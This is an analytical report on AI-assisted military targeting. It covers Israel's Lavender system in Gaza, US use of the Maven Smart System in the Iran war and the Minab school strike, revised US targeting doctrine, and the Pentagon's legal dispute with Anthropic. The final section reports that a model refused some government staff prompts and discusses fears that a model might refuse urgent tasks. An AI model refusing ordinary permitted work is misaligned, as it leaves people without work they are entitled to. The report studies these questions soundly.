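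Before the war, according to the officers, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, after a long check on each. Sources told the Guardian that colleagues would discuss the target and a legal adviser would sign off, according to Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza*. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, regardless of rank, which was far too many to check this way. About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's names and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved general use of the lists.

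The officers told Abraham that from then on nobody had to look at the intelligence behind a name. A senior officer, B., said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, confirming that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Tracking programs, one of them called "Where's Daddy?", then alerted an officer when the man entered his family's house, and the air force bombed it, usually at night. Three officers said the army used only unguided bombs on junior members, to save expensive ones.

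Two of the officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed a strike on a junior member to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. B. recalled that the limit fell to five after a week and then rose again. The army several times approved killing more than 100 civilians in a strike on a battalion or brigade commander.

### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) published its own explanation in June 2024 and updated it in October 2026. The IDF (2024) calls Lavender a general-purpose database that cross-references existing intelligence, and says that being listed in it is never enough to make someone a target. It says an analyst must independently examine the basis for any suggestion, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target. A commander outside intelligence then assesses the expected civilian harm for that individual strike and decides whether to carry it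 out. The IDF says the tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error.

The IDF went further in its reply to the Guardian in April 2024, denying that it used any AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". That is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, which Abraham obtained on video. The head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a tool that found "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. His team ranked the results and set a threshold, though he stressed that people made the decisions. UPI (2024) also doubted that the word "database" makes much difference, because Israel claims the right to attack any member of Hamas, so a list of suspected members is in effect a list of potential targets.

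Most of the other denials concern what IDF directives require, while the officers describe what they did. Both accounts could be true if the written procedure required an independent check and a unit under pressure skipped it. The military's stronger argument is that intelligence staff take part in the early stages, so they may know little about what lawyers and commanders do later. B. said that his approval was subject to an examination of collateral damage.

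The New York Times supported +972's account of permitted civilian deaths when it reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. The military told the newspaper that its rules had changed after the attack but remained lawful. In October 2026, however, the military said that its directives had "never granted automatic authorization" for a fixed number of civilians, according to Ynet's *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*.

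That statement was part of a rebuttal of *NAZA*, a documentary by Abraham and Rachel Szor named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The film won a jury prize at Venice in September 2026, according to JNS's *Netanyahu calls for criminal investigation against ‘NAZA’ film participants*. It is based on interviews with 24 anonymous people, one of whom said that Lavender had a 15 percent error rate and had attributed 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* found serious weaknesses in the film: viewers rarely learn what job a speaker held, some subtitles are stronger than the Hebrew, and the filmmakers did not ask the IDF for a response before release. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied that its journalists had interviewed more than 100 sources over three years and used leaked classified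 documents, according to Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film*.

On 11 October Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked for a criminal investigation of the soldiers who took part. Their anonymity is therefore understandable, but it leaves outsiders with few ways to check what they say.

### Working the numbers

The officers' best-known figures are that Lavender marked 37,000 people, that about 10 percent of them were marked in error, and that each check took about 20 seconds. If these figures are accurate, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people, and one person could have checked the whole list in about 206 hours. The table shows how much work slower checks would have taken.

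| Time spent on each name | Total for 37,000 names | Working days for ten officers, at eight hours a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 206 hours | under 3 |
| 10 minutes | 6,167 hours | 77 |
| 1 hour | 37,000 hours | 463 |

A small team could not have spent an hour on each name in the first weeks of a war, but ten minutes may have been feasible. The army could have assigned 50 people to ten-minute checks and finished in about 15 days. B. said he handled dozens of names a day. Checking even 60 names for 20 seconds each takes only 20 minutes, so lack of time may not fully explain why the checks were so short.

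The 10 percent figure is uncertain. If the sample was 300 names, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 7 and 13 percent, or 2,400 to 5,000 people. The threshold is a bigger problem. B. said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower score, and people with lower scores are more likely to be civilians. If 20,000 people were above the original threshold, with 10 percent wrongly marked, and a lower threshold added 17,000 more, with 30 percent wrongly marked, the list would contain 7,100 errors, a rate of 19 percent, even though the original sample was sound. These numbers are invented, but lowering the threshold would raise the error rate of any such list.

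The checkers counted a target as correct if he was affiliated with Hamas, which ran Gaza's government as well as an armed wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data included employees of the Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition of affiliation, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The check for a man's voice would not have caught that mistake. It also would not have caught cases where a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or some other man, which B. said accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes.

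The number of wrongful deaths cannot be calculated from these figures. The army did not strike everyone on the list, the list's size changed with the threshold and 37,000 was its peak, and the IDF denies that a kill list existed. The 15 percent in *NAZA* comes from one unnamed speaker, so it does little to confirm or correct the earlier figure. Gaza's Health Ministry put the war's overall death toll at more than 72,000 by February 2026, but that total does not show how many of the deaths involved Lavender.

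The figures are better evidence about how a limit on civilian deaths per strike works. If the army had struck all 37,000 people and killed 20 civilians each time, 740,000 civilians would have died, almost a third of Gaza's population. The actual toll was far lower, but a limit on each strike would not have prevented that outcome, because it doesn't cap the number of strikes. Ben Daniel's central argument against Israel is that the law examines attacks one at a time, which reveals very little about the overall result once an army produces targets by the thousand.

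### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Under the law of armed conflict, the principle of distinction allows attacks on members of an organised armed group, who can be lawful targets even when asleep at home. One of Abraham's critical sources accepted this. It is difficult to know who is a member. The ICRC limits membership to people with a continuous combat role, which excludes police officers and civil defence workers who do no fighting, while some states define membership more broadly. The Israeli officers were also unsure, and one asked whether it includes someone who helps Hamas without a salary or someone who has left.

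No rule sets a maximum error rate, and an attacker who makes an honest mistake after proper checks has not broken the rule. An attacker who knows that one name in ten is wrong, but has no procedure for finding which, is in a different position. NATO's standard of reasonable certainty applies to each person targeted, so an officer cannot meet it with an average error rate for the whole list. The officer would at least need to know that person's score and the evidence behind it.

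The reported workflow seems hardest to reconcile with the duty of precautions. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target. The tracking software was designed to detect when targets were at home with their families, where they usually pose no immediate threat, so there would usually be time for further checks. The duty also covers the choice of weapon and timing, so the expense of guided bombs would not by itself justify dropping unguided ones on family homes at night. The IDF says it weighs humanitarian considerations when choosing munitions, that most were precision-guided, and that aircraft computers calculate the release point of the rest.

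A ceiling of 20 could be a lawful internal limit under the proportionality rule if commanders still weighed each strike below it. The officers said that commanders did not, and that the number applied regardless of the junior target's importance. Uncertainty also reduces the expected military advantage to be weighed against civilian harm. If there is a 90 percent chance that the man is a fighter and an 80 percent chance that he is at home, the strike has only a 72 percent chance of hitting a fighter, while his family faces the full danger if they are in the house. Abraham reported that officers sometimes bombed a house without checking in real time that the target was inside.

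In *"Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system"* (September 2026), the German site netzpolitik.org interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis that found that Lavender violates humanitarian law. If the officers' account is accurate, that conclusion is persuasive, at least on the duty to take precautions. But the software could be lawful if, as the IDF says, an independent check and an individual assessment precede every strike. The legal answer therefore depends on facts that outsiders cannot yet establish.

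### Why rules on autonomous weapons miss it

Software proposed a man as a target, an officer approved him, a commander ordered the strike and a pilot dropped an unguided bomb, so no weapon selected a target. A human was formally in the loop, although nobody required B. to know why Lavender had marked a particular man. A policy copied from the Pentagon's directive would not have covered Lavender. Neither would a treaty limited to weapons that choose targets after activation, which Israel has resisted anyway. The American targeting software used in the war with Iran also falls outside both the directive and such a treaty.

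Weapons review might close some of the gap. Article 36 covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". A narrow reading excludes software that injures nobody, just as it excludes maps and radios, which armies don't send for review. On a broader reading, a "method" includes how forces use their weapons, so a procedure that turns scores into strikes on homes is covered even if the database alone is not. Klonowska (2022), in *Article 36*, argued for extending reviews to decision-support systems that are integral to military decisions.

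The broad reading makes more sense where a program's output goes almost directly into strike orders. Under that reading, the legal question depends on which account of Lavender is correct. The system looks like a reference tool as the IDF describes it, but like part of a method of attack as the officers describe it. Israel is not a party to the Protocol, so Article 36 does not bind it in either case. For a state that is bound, a useful review would test error rates at several thresholds and on displaced people. It would also have to set a fixed threshold, because otherwise an officer who needed more targets could quickly change it and make the review's results inapplicable.

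### Experiments on automation bias

Human review of a system's recommendations is more useful the more often reviewers reject the wrong ones. Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive, and Lauren Kahn studied this in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants made a judgement, received advice attributed to a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the tendency levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The difficulty of the task and how competent the aid was said to be also affected how people used the advice.

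This suggests that slight familiarity with AI can be worse than none, which is a concern for armies that plan to rely on a short training course. But the study compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than training anyone.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) found a stronger effect. More than 500 people played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or allies, then one of the images without its mark, and had to decide whether to fire. A robot then gave an opinion that was in fact random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decision in more than half of cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50 percent, the level expected by chance. They had little to rely on besides a fading memory, so the experiment probably exaggerates how often a trained analyst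 with a full file would defer to a machine.

Participants in both experiments made their own judgement before they received the machine's output. According to Abraham's sources, officers using Lavender didn't have to make their own judgement, and treated its output essentially as an order. If so, the failure was worse than automation bias. Training people to be sceptical would not have helped much when the procedure gave them no reason to look at the evidence.

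### The case for the software

Some of the officers who described Lavender also defended it. One of them, B., trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, and everyone in the room had lost someone. Another said that in war there is no time to build a case against every junior fighter, and that he could live with the margin of error. Neustein (2026) presents the system as inevitable in *On the AI-Driven Targeting System in Gaza*. According to the summary of her argument in Lebanon24's *Who Chooses the Targets in Gaza?*, Israel was fighting on several fronts under foreign pressure to finish quickly, with more than 240 hostages in Gaza. She also argues that human analysts make mistakes and have biases too, and that without automation the army might have turned to cruder methods of attack.

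It is fair to compare Lavender with the older, manual process, but nobody has published an error rate for the manual process. Lavender's 10 percent figure comes from staff testing it on a sample. Software also makes records easier to keep. It could log each score, the threshold in force that day, the evidence an officer opened and how long he spent on it, which would give an investigator far more information than the officer's recollection. It is not publicly known whether the IDF keeps such logs. The IDF says its assessments after strikes have led to reviews of hundreds of incidents.

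An army can become more accurate and still carry out more wrongful strikes if it attacks more people. If it attacks 100 people with a 10 percent error rate, it hits 10 wrong targets. If it halves the error rate but attacks 1,000, it hits 50. Ben Daniel describes a government that wanted a large number of strikes. According to a later account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, Netanyahu asked two days into the war why the air force had struck 1,500 targets instead of 5,000. The software removed the shortage of approved targets that had limited the strikes, though it did not create the demand for them.

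### Suppliers step in

The clearest outside restriction on an Israeli intelligence unit came from Microsoft. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200 was storing a vast archive of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their sources said the archive had been used to help prepare airstrikes in Gaza. In May, Microsoft had said that it found no evidence of its technology being used to harm people there, but acknowledged that it could not see what customers did on their own servers.

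On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025) that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Its review had relied on Microsoft's own business records, not on the customer's data, and had found support for parts of the reporting. Smith cited the ban on mass surveillance of civilians in the company's terms of service, so he did not need to decide whether any strike was lawful. The terms let Microsoft act quickly on evidence that no weapons rule would have covered. But the decision did not stop the surveillance. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data, and that sources expected it to go to Amazon.

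Contracts can also prevent a supplier from cutting off a customer. In October 2025 the same three outlets reported that Israel's cloud agreement with Google and Amazon, Project Nimbus, bars the companies from doing so to Israeli agencies or military units, even if those customers break the companies' terms of service.

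## The revised US targeting doctrine and the use of AI in the Iran war

Software also helped choose targets in the American air campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Directive 3000.09 does not cover that software. The officers who use it follow joint targeting doctrine, which the Joint Staff revised in April.

### What doctrine can require

Joint doctrine explains how the American armed services should fight together. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025), it provides principles to "guide the employment of joint forces", mainly for the headquarters that plan and run campaigns.

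Commanders may depart from doctrine if they have a reason, unlike a directive. Rules of engagement are orders to troops about when, where and against whom they may use force in a particular operation, and breaking them can lead to a court martial. For a building beside a school, doctrine might advise staff to confirm the building's use from a second source, while the rules of engagement might forbid a strike without a general's approval.

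The chairman of the Joint Chiefs also issues an instruction with detailed standards for target development. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page edition with a warning in bold type that careless target development could have "negative strategic repercussions for the United States and its allies".

Changing doctrine takes less authority than changing the directive, and the procedure does not require the defense secretary's signature. The head of a Joint Staff directorate can approve a publication at this level or delegate approval to another general or admiral. The services and regional commands comment on drafts and can vote on disputed passages. They can also formally object to a passage that might violate the law of war or that conflicts with department policy.

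### The April 2026 revision

The new edition is unclassified, but the Joint Staff has not released it. Public knowledge of it comes from Bloomberg, whose journalists read it and described it in a June report that NDTV carried. The latest public edition dates from 2018, and the military had last updated the text in September 2024.

A new chapter on the future of targeting says that humans currently start each action, and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future war and rivals' progress with AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

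Doctrine normally covers what forces can already do. In November 2025 the Joint Chiefs of Staff introduced "futures chapters" to cover possible future challenges, and the passage on AI seems to belong to one of these. If so, it does not authorise any commander to let software start an attack today, and an autonomous weapon would still have to meet the directive's requirements. The passage's effect also depends on what "actions" means. Software initiates an action whether it sends a drone to look at a building or fires a missile at it, but the directive would regulate only the missile. The passages Bloomberg quotes don't specify which kind of action is meant.

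The same document says that forces "must exercise caution to avoid over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix on the history of automation in targeting warns that automation does not replace human thinking. Commanders remain responsible for priorities, effects and timing, whatever tool they use. The document also acknowledges that relying on AI alone raises serious moral and legal problems and requires unambiguous ethical guidelines, but it doesn't supply any.

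A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI "technologies do not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The official was describing the present, so this doesn't contradict the new chapter, which concerns the future. The Joint Staff called the revision significant and said it came from a multi-year process that drew on exercises, wargames and other lessons. It is unclear whether lessons from Iran played any part.

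Some of the changes appear in a public document. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026), the service's targeting publication of 1 May incorporates updates from the joint text, including 50 revised definitions, and adds requirements on reducing civilian harm. The newsletter's summary does not mention AI in targeting.

### The Maven Smart System

The Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir, is the software at the centre of American targeting. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage with computer vision for possible militant hideouts. The system now combines radar signals, satellite and drone imagery, intercepted communications and other sources on one map. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation, counts more than 150 data inputs.

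According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), an officer can ask Maven for a list of targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by importance. Maven can then propose which unit should strike, with which munition and from which direction. After the attack, it can process damage reports and produce a new list. Since late 2024 it has also drawn on Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Anthropic later fell out with the Pentagon over limits on military use.

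Officers are supposed to review every target before a commander orders a strike. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that Maven replaced eight or nine systems, so a commander could go from identifying a target to acting on it in a single program. Using a single program removes a safeguard, though a poor one, because staff who copy a target from one system to another have to read the entry again.

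Every US combatant command used Maven by March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg decided that month to make it a "program of record", which gives it stable funding. NATO bought a version for its operational headquarters in 2025.

There are few independent figures on how well it works, and Stanley was speaking at Palantir's own conference. Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the Minab strike told Bloomberg that much of the work on target lists had taken staff hours in past conflicts but took several minutes before the Iran war. That work includes assessing whether a target fits the operation's objectives, which is different from checking that the target is what the file describes.

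Public evidence on Maven's accuracy is limited and dated. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified tanks about 84 percent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 percent of the time and less than 30 percent in snow. The models have presumably improved since, and recognising tanks is a small part of what Maven now does. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir appears to have published an error rate for the targets Maven proposed in Iran.

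### What AI did in the campaign

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Klare cites a White House count of 8 April that they had struck more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, including over 2,000 command-and-control sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial ones. The White House called all of them legitimate military targets, but journalists documented the destruction of civilian buildings.

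Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, said on 11 March that AI tools helped his staff "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". These statements show that AI was widely used, but not how many of the 13,000 targets were first suggested by software.

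Many of the targets probably came from lists that people compiled before the war. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cites former officials who say Central Command maintains a target list for the region that the United States has built up over decades. Fixed sites such as bases go on the list long before a war, and military lawyers review it. AI mostly helps with targets that are unknown or moving. His sources said the language model scanned and summarised documents, and they considered such models far from able to make targeting decisions.

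Israeli officers said Lavender scored people and produced names that the army had not had before. For fixed sites in Iran, by contrast, Maven seems mainly to have sorted and ranked existing records and matched the sites with weapons. Errors in those records could pass through Maven quickly.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to Bloomberg's investigation. Klare gives a total of over 170.

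The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility for the Minab school strike. President Trump at first suggested that Iran was to blame, and said in July that nobody would ever be able to say what happened. But Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reported that weapons analysts had identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. By early March, a preliminary military review had found that American forces were probably responsible. The fuller account of what went wrong comes from unnamed officials who took part in the Pentagon's inquiry and spoke in September, when its report was still unpublished.

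The school stood on land that had been part of a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that new walls and entrances separated it from the base by 2017, and that it had painted walls, a football pitch and play markings by 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a Guard facility.

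Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to New York Times reporting relayed by Futurism. Völkerrechtsblog explains that officers are expected to check such data, when it is old, against recent imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. They appear not to have done so adequately. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a finding that targeting staff used images about seven years old that did not show the school. But judging by the commercial pictures, an image from 2019 should have shown the walls and the pitch. The military's images may have been older than reported, or perhaps nobody recognised what they showed.

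The first reports attributed the mistake to people. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to be the cause, and Albergotti's sources agreed. They pointed to analysts who missed small changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to add it to the database. The school could also be found by searching Iranian business listings. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake and might have prevented it.

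In September, officials from the inquiry described a larger role for AI. They told Bloomberg that staff had entered the site into Maven under its old classification, and that it was among the recommended targets for the first day. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. A Palantir spokesperson responded that the company is not responsible for the data that goes into Maven or for finding flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it. This suggests that Maven did not do this check in February, at least not in the way the Central Command staff expected.

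No public evidence shows that a model classified the school as a military building. The label came from a database that people had failed to correct. Anonymous but well-placed officials have said that people relied on software for a check it was not making. Participants in the experiments on automation bias deferred to a machine's explicit output, whereas some staff at Central Command seem to have treated the absence of a warning as confirmation. That mistake may be harder to notice because there is no output to question.

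The legal case against the strike doesn't depend on AI. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued in March that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. According to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, a UN fact-finding mission found in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in Minab and in Lamerd, where a strike killed 22 people. The mission's report is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council, which received the report, had accomplished nothing for human rights.

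A breach of the duty to take precautions is easier to establish than a crime, because a crime also requires a guilty state of mind. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that a gross failure to verify a target can be evidence of intent or recklessness, and that the failure here was so obvious that innocence is hard to argue. But this is difficult to apply to any one person, because in the officials' account one analyst recorded the change in the wrong place, others didn't update the database, and someone else relied on Maven to detect the error. A prosecutor would need to show that at least one of them knew of the risk and accepted it.

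### Minutes per target

The officials told Bloomberg that the administration wanted an overwhelming first day and that this order shortened the time for finalising targets. Reviewers check planned targets a final time in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to Albergotti. The average time for each target is the number of review teams multiplied by the minutes available, divided by the number of targets. The table assumes that teams work around the clock in shifts and review each target once.

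| Targets and time available | Minutes per target with one team | Minutes per target with ten teams | Teams needed for an hour on each target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 48 hours | 2.9 | 29 | 21 |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 1.4 | 14 | 42 |
| 342 targets in 24 hours, the average over 38 days | 4.2 | 42 | 15 |

Central Command has not published how many people review its targets, so the true number could be well above or below these figures. Staff can also check a fixed site years before a war, and they had years to correct the file on Minab. They do not have that time when a missile launcher appears in the middle of a campaign.

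If software lets a planner produce a target list in five minutes instead of five hours, the staff could spend the saved time checking it. But if the commander asks for three times as many targets instead, reviewers have a third as long for each one unless more reviewers are added. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

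Extra minutes might not have saved the school, though. More time helps if the reviewer uses it to look for evidence outside the file, but a reviewer could have spent an hour on a file that described a Guard facility and still approved the target. Albergotti notes that reviewers who did not compare new satellite photographs with old ones would have had little reason to doubt the target.

Software could help with that search. Several targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public websites such as Google Maps could flag anomalies for a human to examine. If it flagged 50 of the 1,000 targets, ten teams working for 24 hours could spend two hours on each flagged target and almost nine minutes on each of the others. This would be a better use of the same staff than spending 14 minutes on every target, but only if the software rarely missed a school, because reviewers would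 look less closely at targets it had not flagged. Before relying on it, Central Command would need to test it on sites known to have changed use and publish, or at least record, how many it missed.

### Fewer people to prevent civilian harm

In August 2021 an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians after the military misidentified its target. The following year Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan to reduce such deaths. *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, traces the plan to work under the first Trump administration. The Pentagon then built up teams that map where civilians live and work, estimate how many are near a target and propose less dangerous ways to strike.

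Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut staff across several of them by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Nobody from that team reviewed the Minab site, partly because of the cuts and partly because commanders had decided to leave the team out of planning. Such reviews were routine in recent years, but no rule required them.

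The team might have missed the mistake, since its members might have started from the same database. But mapping the civilian surroundings of a base includes looking for schools, and this one operated openly. Even at its full strength of ten, the team could not have examined 1,000 targets closely in two days. It would have had to begin earlier or concentrate on sites near homes and public buildings.

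The revised doctrine puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm, which the Joint Staff named as one of the key updates. The Air Force's version includes requirements on civilian harm. Headquarters have so few specialists that they will struggle to meet these requirements unless ordinary targeting staff take over the work. In October, Central Command held a symposium on the subject with technical experts and some foreign allies, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

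The inquiry's findings would help Congress judge which of these checks to restore. In July, Democratic senators asked for the findings to be released within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). By October, the officials who described the inquiry considered its report nearly complete, but Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. The Senate's draft defence bill would compel the report's release. The House Armed Services Committee's version would require the Pentagon to give the committee the report within 30 days of completion. The Pentagon maintains that the investigation is still under way, and the 30 days would not start while it holds that position.

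## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over permitted uses

Anthropic supplied its language model Claude, which runs inside Maven, on condition that nobody use Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". Neither the Pentagon's directive nor its doctrine contains these limits. The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain, and a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September 2026.

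### The two bans and the case for them

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the military version had looser terms than the commercial one. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), those terms allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. For a long time the two remaining bans did not worry the Pentagon. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

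Anthropic's ban on autonomous warfare was stricter than Directive 3000.09, because it would not have let a weapon that picks its own targets run on Claude even with senior officials' approval. But the ban did not cover decision-support software, so officers could still use Claude to summarise intelligence or help rank targets, as Maven did in the Iran campaign. Anthropic's terms would therefore not have protected the school in Minab.

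Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude could not yet do this work dependably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. In a public statement on 26 February, he wrote that some uses were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". His objection applies to current models, and better models and tests could resolve it. It carries some weight because the company that trains a model usually knows more than the buyer about how the model fails.

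The argument about surveillance was that AI makes new forms of it possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For example, an agency might lawfully hold millions of scattered records of where people went and what they bought, but not have enough staff to read them. The agency could use a model to combine the records into a profile of each person, and it would need no new legal power to do so.

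### The Pentagon's demand

In a memo of 9 January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He later wrote that the department must have "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose".

The best argument for the Pentagon's position is that commanders need to know in advance what their software will do. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a ban. An officer under attack can't wait for a supplier's approval. According to Lawfare, the government also feared that Anthropic might train undisclosed guardrails into the model that reflected the company's "private view of morality" and could endanger troops and civilians.

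The evidence for these fears was limited. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports in the court record linked this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The California court found no sign that Anthropic had tried to stop the operation, and noted that Amodei had told the Pentagon the company did not object.

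### The break

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to provide Claude without the bans. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that the company is a danger and the second that it is essential. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

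At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth directed the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company, even work unrelated to defence.

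Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." The department's chief information officer then gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts.

### Two statutes, two results

Anthropic needed two lawsuits because Hegseth had used two statutes. A federal district court could hear the challenge to his use of one, but only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review exclusions under the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018.

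| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Law Hegseth used | Section 3252 of Title 10 | The 2018 supply-chain act |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Early ruling | 26 March: blocked the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the exclusion |
| Final ruling | 27 August: for Anthropic on most claims | 25 September: for the Pentagon, by two votes to one |
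| Free speech | The government retaliated against Anthropic's criticism | The refused contract term caused the exclusion, not the criticism |

Judge Rita Lin, in California, found that Anthropic could not see, change or shut down a model once it was on the Pentagon's systems. Anthropic's bans were therefore only a contractual limit. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining argument was that it could not "trust" the company. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make an example of a critic. She also found that section 3252 did not authorize Hegseth to stop contractors from dealing with Anthropic on unrelated work.

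The D.C. Circuit's majority reasoned that although Anthropic may be unable to alter Claude after delivery, it shapes the model's behaviour when it trains each new version, and the Pentagon will need new versions. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He saw no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that they were irrelevant, because the 2018 act covers anyone who manipulates a product so that it fails to perform.

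Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside the words around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it means deliberate, deceptive subversion, so an open refusal to permit certain uses would not qualify. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or be labelled a threat.

The majority's reading ignores motive, so it could cover almost any AI supplier whose models' refusals displease the Pentagon, since every developer trains its models to refuse some requests. But a model that refuses an urgent order does the same damage whatever its developer intended. Testing each version before use would catch some refusals, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers already do this. Lin noted that the record contained no explanation of why these tests were not enough.

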